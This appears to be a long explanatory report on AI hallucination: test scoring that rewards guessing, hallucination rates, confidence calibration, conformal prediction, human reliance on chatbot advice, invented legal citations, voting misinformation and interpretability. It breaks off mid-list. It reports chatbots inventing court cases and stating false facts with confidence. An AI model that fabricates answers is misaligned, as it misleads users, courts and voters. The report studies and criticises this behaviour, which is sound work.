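Declining to answer makes a model less useful. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A database that answers only fixed questions can be accurate, but its range is narrow. To be both useful and truthful, a chatbot must decline selectively, so it needs some way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

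Search engines can supply facts that training left out, but a model with access to one still sometimes needs to decline to answer. When a search fails, the model must either guess or report that it found nothing.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train base models further before releasing them, but this has not taught the models to decline to answer more often. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

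When a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or declined one, guessing never lowers the score. Guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns nothing. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines the remaining 40, while the second guesses at them and gets 10 right. The second model scores 70 points to the first's 60, although it gave 30 false answers.

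Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should charge for errors and state the charge in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect to earn

`p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)`

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper lists 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.) At t = 0.75, a coin-flip guess earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3, or minus 1 point on average. The model that guessed at 40 questions would fall from 70 points to minus 20, while the one that declined would keep its 60.

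Several national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the tests that developers already compete on to do the same, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh them. They also want each test to state how confident a model should be before it answers, since no single model can suit every unstated threshold. For example, a model giving medical advice should decline to answer more readily than one playing a quiz game.

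Their explanation rests on a survey of tests and an argument about incentives, not on an experiment that changed the grading and measured how often a model guessed. If hallucination in finished models does depend on what developers reward, models of similar ability should differ widely in how often they guess.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer in their own words without tools, so they cannot search the web. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

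`incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)`

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 60 right, 20 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines 15. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent, although only 20 per cent of all its responses were wrong.

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
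|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the GPT-6.2 Astra figure in a November 2026 article on the model's release, and the other three in late October. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, was "high" for the Gemini models and "maximum" for the other two, so the models were not tested under quite the same conditions. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each failed to answer about 1,200 questions correctly, the sampling error on each rate would be about three percentage points, much smaller than the gap between those two models and the Gemini models.

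A model can have a low rate without being good, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The firm therefore also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.

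Combining the net scores with the hallucination rates gives the number of right and wrong answers behind them. Carbon must have got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong, and Opus 5.5 about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. Which model is better depends on what a wrong answer costs:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence at which answering pays | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
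|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 59 | 65 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 13 |

Opus 5.5 is ahead only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. These scores rest on the assumption that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. If the instructions stated a higher penalty, Opus 5.5 might decline to answer more often and lose fewer points.

Argon's 4 per cent also has a drawback. Its net score is no higher than 46, the third-best score on the list, so it got at most about 49 per cent of the questions right.

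Rates a year earlier were much higher. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 81 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 64 per cent for Grok 4, and reports that only four of 40 models had a positive net score. Version 1.1 of the test has since dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. But this change is unlikely to explain the fall from 88 to 11 per cent in Google's leading models.

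Companies' own figures can look quite different. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the company changed the model's stated hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2 per cent within hours. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. A hallucination rate means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. Opus 5.5 gave false answers to about 17 per cent of all questions in AA-Omniscience, or 50 per cent of those it did not answer correctly.

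Some of the incentives have also changed. Artificial Analysis (2025), like Kalai and colleagues, criticised tests that don't penalise wrong answers, and its main ranking of models now gives credit for not guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of the ranking score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 per cent. If a model gets 60 per cent right and declines everything else, one more guess raises its score only if the guess has more than about a 56 per cent chance of being right. If the model already guesses on half the questions it can't answer, the threshold is about 77 per cent. Other tests in the same ranking still give no credit for declining.

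### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if something in it distinguishes the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to train this ability directly. They gave multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic to ten small models with public parameters. For each question, they recorded the probability each model gave the correct option, then trained a copy of that model to predict this probability before answering.

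Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the training questions had not included. Part of the improvement may come from a difference in measurement, since the researchers took confidence from the untrained models' written replies but from the trained models' internal state.

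They then asked whether the trained models had learned to predict accuracy or consistency, meaning how far a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. They divided the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) by its largest possible value, then subtracted the result from 1 to get consistency. If a model gives 97 per cent to a wrong option and 1 per cent to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

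When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained and tested on medical questions, its confidence correlated more closely with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). When it reliably chose the same wrong option, it predicted far too high an accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25 per cent, the result of random guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

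The difference depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic models were trained on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication, then tested on easy multiplication. The medical test covered whole specialties, such as ophthalmology, that were absent from training. When the arithmetic-trained models answered questions in science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency too. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

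Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned how well they did on familiar kinds of question, which did not carry over to other subjects, and learned to report how settled their own answers were, which did. A settled answer can still be false, because a model trained on text that repeats a mistake may be as settled on it as on a fact. Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors may be impossible to detect from the inside. They also cite research in which people's confidence in what they perceived followed their own consistency more closely than their accuracy, so the problem may not be unique to machines.

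The study's findings may not hold for today's leading systems, because its models were small, chose from a list and answered without reasoning first. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found much better results without any training. They asked models from two families the same 100 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. The AUC was 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Asking for three more answers and counting how many agreed gave AUCs of only 0.765 and 0.790.

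These figures are less certain than they look because the models made only nine and eight errors, so each error has a large effect on the AUC. One more wrong answer, given with more confidence than any right one, would have lowered the AUC of 0.956 to about 0.86. Rewording the request for a confidence score also moved 4 to 9 per cent of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. A company might use such a threshold to decide which answers a person should check.

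Meyer and colleagues also found the type of error that Yax and colleagues describe. In four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all the extra answers agreed with the wrong one. Checking whether a model repeats itself would have caught the three invented birthdays, but it would have made these six wrong answers look more reliable.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses information from outside the current answer, a record of tasks the model has done and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the method retrieves the records of similar ones, asks the model to name any recurring mistake and has it state its confidence again. The method separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as taking ten answers and counting how many agreed, and its calibration error was much lower. A record from another model usually worked nearly as well, but it failed where the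 two models made different mistakes. Someone has to grade the past work, which is easy for code that passes or fails a test and hard for advice whose results appear years later.

### A guarantee for sets of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, and a counting argument guarantees how often the set contains the right one, even if the model's confidence is inaccurate.

Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible diagnosis. Engineers take 99 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. For each patient, they calculate a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. They then pick the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. For a new patient, the system returns every diagnosis with a misfit score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15 per cent.

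If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the misfit score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the general rule that choosing the score at rank k among m past cases guarantees a coverage of k/(m + 1).

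The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a worse model produces larger sets. A doctor who receives a set of 12 diagnoses can see that the model is not much help. But the guarantee requires new patients to resemble past ones, so it no longer holds under distribution shift.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose one group makes up 5 per cent of patients, and the sets contain the right answer for 52 per cent of that group and 92 per cent of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 52, or 90 per cent, so the guarantee is met even though the sets miss the right answer for almost half of the smaller group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that many users want to know that a prediction is valid for a particular individual, but that nobody can guarantee this exactly without making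 assumptions about the data.

If engineers know the groups in advance, they can apply the method to each one separately. If a group makes up a twentieth of 1,000 past patients, it has about 50 of them, and using the 46th smallest of their scores as the cutoff guarantees 46/51, or just over 90 per cent. With nine past patients, the engineers can only just reach 90 per cent, by using the largest score. With eight, even the largest score guarantees only 8/9, so they would have to return every possible diagnosis to guarantee 90 per cent.

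If a hospital describes patients in enough detail, such as by exact age, weight and blood count, no past patient will match a new one. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that any method with a strict guarantee for each such case, whatever the data, must return trivial sets. For a numerical answer such as blood pressure, that means an infinitely wide range for almost every patient. Researchers are therefore working on weaker guarantees, such as approximate coverage for similar cases.

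### Ignorance, guessing and settled error

Some of this weakness comes from provable limits. A model cannot supply a birthday that appears in none of the text it can consult, and no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual without assumptions about the data. Both limits would apply to a person or any other machine with the same information. They make some ignorance unavoidable, but confident false answers are unavoidable only for a model that must keep producing text as often as it naturally occurs.

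Guessing is better described as a current weakness than a built-in one. Models built by similar methods in the same autumn guessed on 4 to 59 per cent of the questions they could not answer correctly, as one would expect if the rate depends on what developers reward. Google's models came to guess much less within a year, without a fundamental change in method. Developers can also lower the rate simply by making a model decline more questions, so a reduction means most when accuracy holds up, as it largely did for Carbon. The model that guessed on 59 per cent is one of the strongest available, so general ability alone does not lower the rate.

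Present methods seem limited in detecting errors that a model repeats consistently. Temperature scaling cannot separate these errors from right answers, asking again produces the same answer, and even directly training small models to predict accuracy failed to catch them outside familiar subjects. Larger models that reason before answering may do better, though the six unanimous errors that Meyer and colleagues found came from models whose stated confidence was otherwise very good. The most useful methods against such errors use information from outside the model, such as a graded record of past work or a search for the source of a claim. For example, a model trained on a hundred web pages that copy the same false birth date may give that date every time, and someone has to check a birth certificate to find the mistake.

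## What does confident error do to public knowledge and people's judgement?

Most people who get a false birth date from a chatbot will never see the person's birth certificate, so whether the error spreads depends on whether they doubt the answer. A model that has learned to guess instead of expressing uncertainty gives them little reason to doubt it. Researchers have begun to measure how people respond to such answers.

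### Fewer people answer "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animation *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details so minor that little text online would mention them, which makes a language model likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

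In the first experiment, some people worked alone and others could ask the model each question. Those working alone withheld an answer on 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for those with the model. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded replies, where the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Blank responses counted as withholding, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

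Three larger experiments added financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

| Experiment | Withheld an answer, alone | Withheld an answer, with AI | Right, alone | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
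| Advice on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, people working alone got 27.5 per cent of the questions right overall, compared with 9.2 per cent for people with AI advice. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

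One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. With no money at stake, people working alone gave an average rating of 29.6 and got 28 per cent right. People with AI advice gave an average rating of 75.9 and got 10 per cent right. If the ratings are treated as rough probabilities, the people working alone were well calibrated on average and the people with advice were overconfident.

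Financial incentives helped a little. People asked for advice less often and got more questions right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people working alone. In the experiment that displayed a reminder of the payments with every question, the average person with AI advice would have lost about 36 cents and the average person working alone 3 cents, while declining all six questions would have cost nothing.

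### What the film questions can show

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the model got wrong, so the fall in "I don't know" answers did not come from better information. When an AI system is usually right, following its advice is sensible, and such a fall may only mean that more people now know the answer.

Because of that choice, the experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often got them right, although all three failed on the hardest one. The researchers did not test whether people defer as readily to advice that is mostly right. They used only film trivia, with only pennies at stake, and did not record whether anyone looked an answer up elsewhere.

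The participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right has some reason to trust one about a film, so the results are only weak evidence that people are gullible, and better evidence that they cannot tell from a fluent answer whether to doubt it. If the model had declined to answer or reported low confidence, more people might have been willing to decline too, but the experiments did not test this.

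### Advice that shows its uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed people an AI's uncertainty in different ways. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, along with the AI's answers, four of them right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other three groups also saw one measure of uncertainty, either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the AI's reasoning, or shading on each word that was darker where uncertainty was higher. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

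People who saw a single score or scores for each step became less confident in their own answers, but did not agree with the AI more often. People who saw shaded words did agree with it more often. Scores for each step also made people check less, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up. No version reliably made people's answers more accurate.

The scores themselves may be part of the reason. They came from GPT-4o mini, an older model, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers whose scores were good, because current methods often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

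*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar but small effect among about 200 people who made decisions with AI advice. When the AI reported low certainty, their confidence in their decisions fell by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly more confident when the advice was correct than when it was wrong.

Other ways of prompting doubt work unevenly. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people use AI answers and found that general warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", had the weakest and most mixed effects. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Describing where a system tends to fail also looked promising. Explanations without sources could increase reliance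 on both right and wrong answers, which supports the argument Pinhanez made in *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* (2021), before chatbots became popular. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), marking uncertain words or leaving out the direct answer reduced reliance on wrong advice, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them judge when to trust the advice.

### Invented cases in court

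Filings that cite invented cases make it harder for a court to decide on real law and for each side to answer the other's arguments. In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

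Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has collected court decisions involving AI-invented material since 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total was 2,334 in late November 2026.

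Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) notes that most of the people responsible were representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, in which 53 per cent were citations to cases that did not exist, 26 per cent misdescribed real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations.

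Judges have responded with anything from warnings to suspension. By Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers led to a professional sanction, and 158 led to a fine or an award of fees, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from appearing before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them, filed the result without reading it, and had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course.

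The harm to the hearing itself varies. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. But opponents and judges lose time and money hunting for cases that do not exist. People without lawyers are the most exposed, and they also stand to gain the most from AI's help with legal documents. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case.

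The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and considers the problem limited. Yet *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, had a higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Both findings could be true if users now check more, or if models with search tools find real cases instead of recalling them. Neither finding settles whether the problem is shrinking, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many invented citations pass unnoticed.

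### Voting dates from a chatbot

Elections depend on truthful public information, and some of it, such as a registration deadline, is useless if even slightly wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the November 2026 US midterms. Researchers put voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

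In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 per cent. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's fourth congressional district that were later than the real ones.

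Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, announced on 20 October, in which ChatGPT draws on voting information that Democracy Works, an outside organisation, compiles with state and local officials and keeps up to date.

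Other tests also found a problem, but their results differ on its size. In a test with 2,400 responses, ISD (2026), a research group that studies extremism, found that leading chatbots often gave outdated, unclear or inaccurate answers about voting. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of election answers in a test by Forum AI contained a factual error. In the nonprofit's October test, only 5.1 per cent of all answers contained a clear factual error. The tests used different chatbots, questions and standards, so none of these figures is a general error rate for AI.

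### Judging for oneself

People can rely on others for facts and still have autonomy, the ability to judge for themselves. A voter who gets the polling date from the election office and then chooses a candidate has given up nothing important. People lose some autonomy when they can't tell how far to trust a source, and more when they let it determine what they value.

In an interview with IBM, Capraro, one of the researchers behind the film experiments, similarly distinguished delegating tasks from delegating "what to believe, what to value and what to choose". Chatbots sometimes help users do the latter. NPR's reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all declined at first. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates to match the views the reporters had described.

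People can also use a chatbot to think through a choice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours discussing the ballot with ChatGPT, setting out his own principles and questioning it on immigration. Where one candidate had published little on the subject, ChatGPT said so instead of filling the gap with standard party positions, which is how a chatbot should abstain. But Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warns that chatbots may select material that reinforces users' existing leanings, leaving them more confident without having learned more.

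### Do other sources mislead people as much?

Newspapers, search engines and human advisers also mislead people. In 2021 Pinhanez asked Google in Portuguese for the size of the world economy and got $226 trillion, a figure for total wealth. In English the answer was $84.54 trillion. Courts make mistakes too. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) describes an official notice in which a federal appeals court warned lawyers to check their filings but cited the wrong rule, one about bankruptcy appeals. A law firm and another judge repeated the wrong citation, and nothing suggests that AI was involved.

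Few studies compare AI with these sources directly. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in earlier research people moved only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's opinion. Their own experiments had no human adviser, though, and people may hold weaker opinions about a turtle's colour than about the questions in the earlier research. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car used either ordinary search or an AI search tool that was occasionally wrong. They found the AI tool more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. In a medical study, members of the public using leading models identified conditions no better than those using their usual resources, although the models did better when tested alone.

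Some comparisons favour AI. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said that result would delight a teacher whose students were using a search engine. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an internet search instead, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He added that most voters would not spend hours researching at the county clerk's office. All seven systems in the midterm test were AI, so its 14 per cent figure can't show whether voters would have done better with a search engine or a phone call.

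The evidence therefore does not show that AI misleads people more often than the sources it replaces, but it does suggest two differences in how errors reach people. First, a search may turn up pages that disagree, which can make someone pause, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer. Second, a newspaper's mistake is public, so any reader can spot it and the paper can print a correction, while a chatbot answers one person in private. Its developer can correct later answers, but a voter who has already written down the wrong deadline may never hear about the correction.

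## Why can't people read a model's reasons from its workings?

A voter who doubts a deadline given by a chatbot can ask the election office, but finding out why the chatbot gave that date is much harder, even for the engineers who built it. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced this opacity to three sources: companies keep their systems secret, most people cannot read code, and learned models are so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow them.

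Of the obstacles to reading a model's reasons, only the scale and form of learned models are properties of the algorithm. A court can order a company to disclose a program, and a defendant can hire an expert to read it. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release, is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could read it if the company published it. Publishing a neural network would not let people read its reasons, because of the network's scale and form.

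### What a single parameter reveals

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum, as a linear model does, and passes the total through a simple function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A weight shows how strongly one neuron affects another, but readers can interpret it only if they know what both neurons represent.

A model also has too many weights for a person to read. At one per second, looking at a billion weights would take almost 32 years. The same weight can also take part in many circuits, groups of connected neurons that together carry out a task, and contribute differently to each, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026).

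A model's reasons would be easier to read if each of its neurons stood for one feature, meaning a property of the input such as being written in French. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such neurons as rare in large language models and proposes an explanation called superposition. A network can represent a feature by a pattern of activity across several neurons, and if the patterns overlap slightly, it can represent more features than it has neurons.

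### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has to record three features of a text with only two neurons. It can give each feature a pair of numbers: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for dogs and (−0.5, −0.87) for tax. Drawn as arrows, these pairs are equally long and point 120 degrees apart. When a text has several features, the network adds their pairs together.

To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two products and applies ReLU. For an English text about dogs, the neurons hold −0.5 and 0.87. The reading for dogs is 0.25 + 0.75, or 1. The readings for French and tax are both −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

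| Features in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Dogs reading | Tax reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and dogs | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show why superposition works and how it fails. When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly. When two are present, interference between them halves each reading. When all three are present, they cancel out, and no method can distinguish the text from one that has none of the features.

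The individual neurons are harder to read than the features. Neuron 1 has a value of 0.5 both for a French text about dogs and for a text where French is the only feature present, at half strength, so its value alone is not enough to tell the two texts apart.

Some interference is unavoidable when features outnumber neurons. If a layer stores d features in m dimensions, as directions of equal length 1, the sum of the squared overlaps between them is at least

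`d(d − m) / m`

The overlap of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For three features in two dimensions, the squared overlaps must add up to at least 1.5. The example reaches this minimum because each of its six ordered pairs has an overlap of −0.5, which squares to 0.25. Overlaps can be much smaller in large layers. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the formula allows a typical overlap of about 0.03.

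Such small overlaps do little harm if the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five. Language models encounter many rare features, such as facts about a minor public figure who appears less than once in a million pieces of text, so they probably benefit greatly from superposition.

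The formula proves that the features must overlap, but people may still be able to read them. For example, if one neuron stores the first feature minus the second, a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. Errors occur only in texts with both features. Shi and colleagues show that a linear formula, without ReLU, never accounts for more than half the variation in either feature. A researcher who tried only linear formulas might wrongly conclude that a feature was missing.

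Superposition may not be the whole explanation. A network can also spread features across neurons without any overlap, like a map rotated so that north no longer points up. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings from small networks would hold in real ones. To read a real network's features, researchers also have to find the directions that represent them, using methods that look inside large models.

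### Explaining an output without opening the model

Many post-hoc explanations avoid this problem by treating the model as closed and studying how its output depends on its inputs. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to the model's answers on inputs close to a given case. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky for which the map for "husky" looks nearly the same as the map for "flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

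Shapley values, the basis of a popular method called SHAP, give each input a share of the model's output. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a lender's model gives 10 points for a steady job, 20 for no missed payments, and 30 more for having both. An applicant with both scores 60. To explain that score, someone has to choose a baseline, the case or population used for comparison. Here the baseline is a person with neither, who scores 0.

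The method starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. Each input's contribution depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders.

| Order | Points added by the steady job | Points added by the clean payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 10 | 50 |
| Payment record first | 40 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 35 |

The two values add up to the 60-point difference between the applicant and the baseline. Ten inputs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample of those orders.

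Suppose the baseline is instead a person who has a steady job but has missed payments. That person scores 10. The applicant's job no longer differs from the baseline, so its share drops from 25 to 0, and the payment record gets all 50 points of the difference. The model and the applicant are the same as before. Neither answer is wrong, because each explains the applicant's score relative to a different baseline. An applicant who receives only the numbers might never learn which baseline the lender chose.

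Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose another lender gives 60 points for a clean payment record and ignores jobs. Half its customers have both a steady job and a clean record, and the other half have neither, so the average score is 30. An applicant with both scores 60, which leaves 30 points to explain. The method then needs an expected score for an applicant when only the job is known.

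One version of SHAP fills in the missing payment record at random from the whole population. The expected score then stays at 30 whatever the job, so the job gets 0 points and the record gets 30. The conditional version fills in the record from people with the same job. Everyone with a steady job has a clean record, so learning the job alone raises the expected score from 30 to 60. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be revealed gives the job and the record 15 points each, so the job gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. The first version avoids this error, but only by scoring people who don't exist, such as those with a steady job and missed payments.

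The same confusion has arisen over race. ProPublica, an American news organisation, fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores from COMPAS and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only inputs correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, so the formula could match the scores without showing how COMPAS computed them. Leaving out race would not by itself make COMPAS fair, since the health-care program that favoured White patients did not use race either. But people trying to correct a disparity need to know which input produces it.

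### What the impossibility theorem proves

People often use these numbers to predict what would happen if an input changed. A rejected applicant might see a large positive value for income and conclude that earning more would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their theorem covers every method that has two properties:

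- It is complete, meaning that the values add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline.
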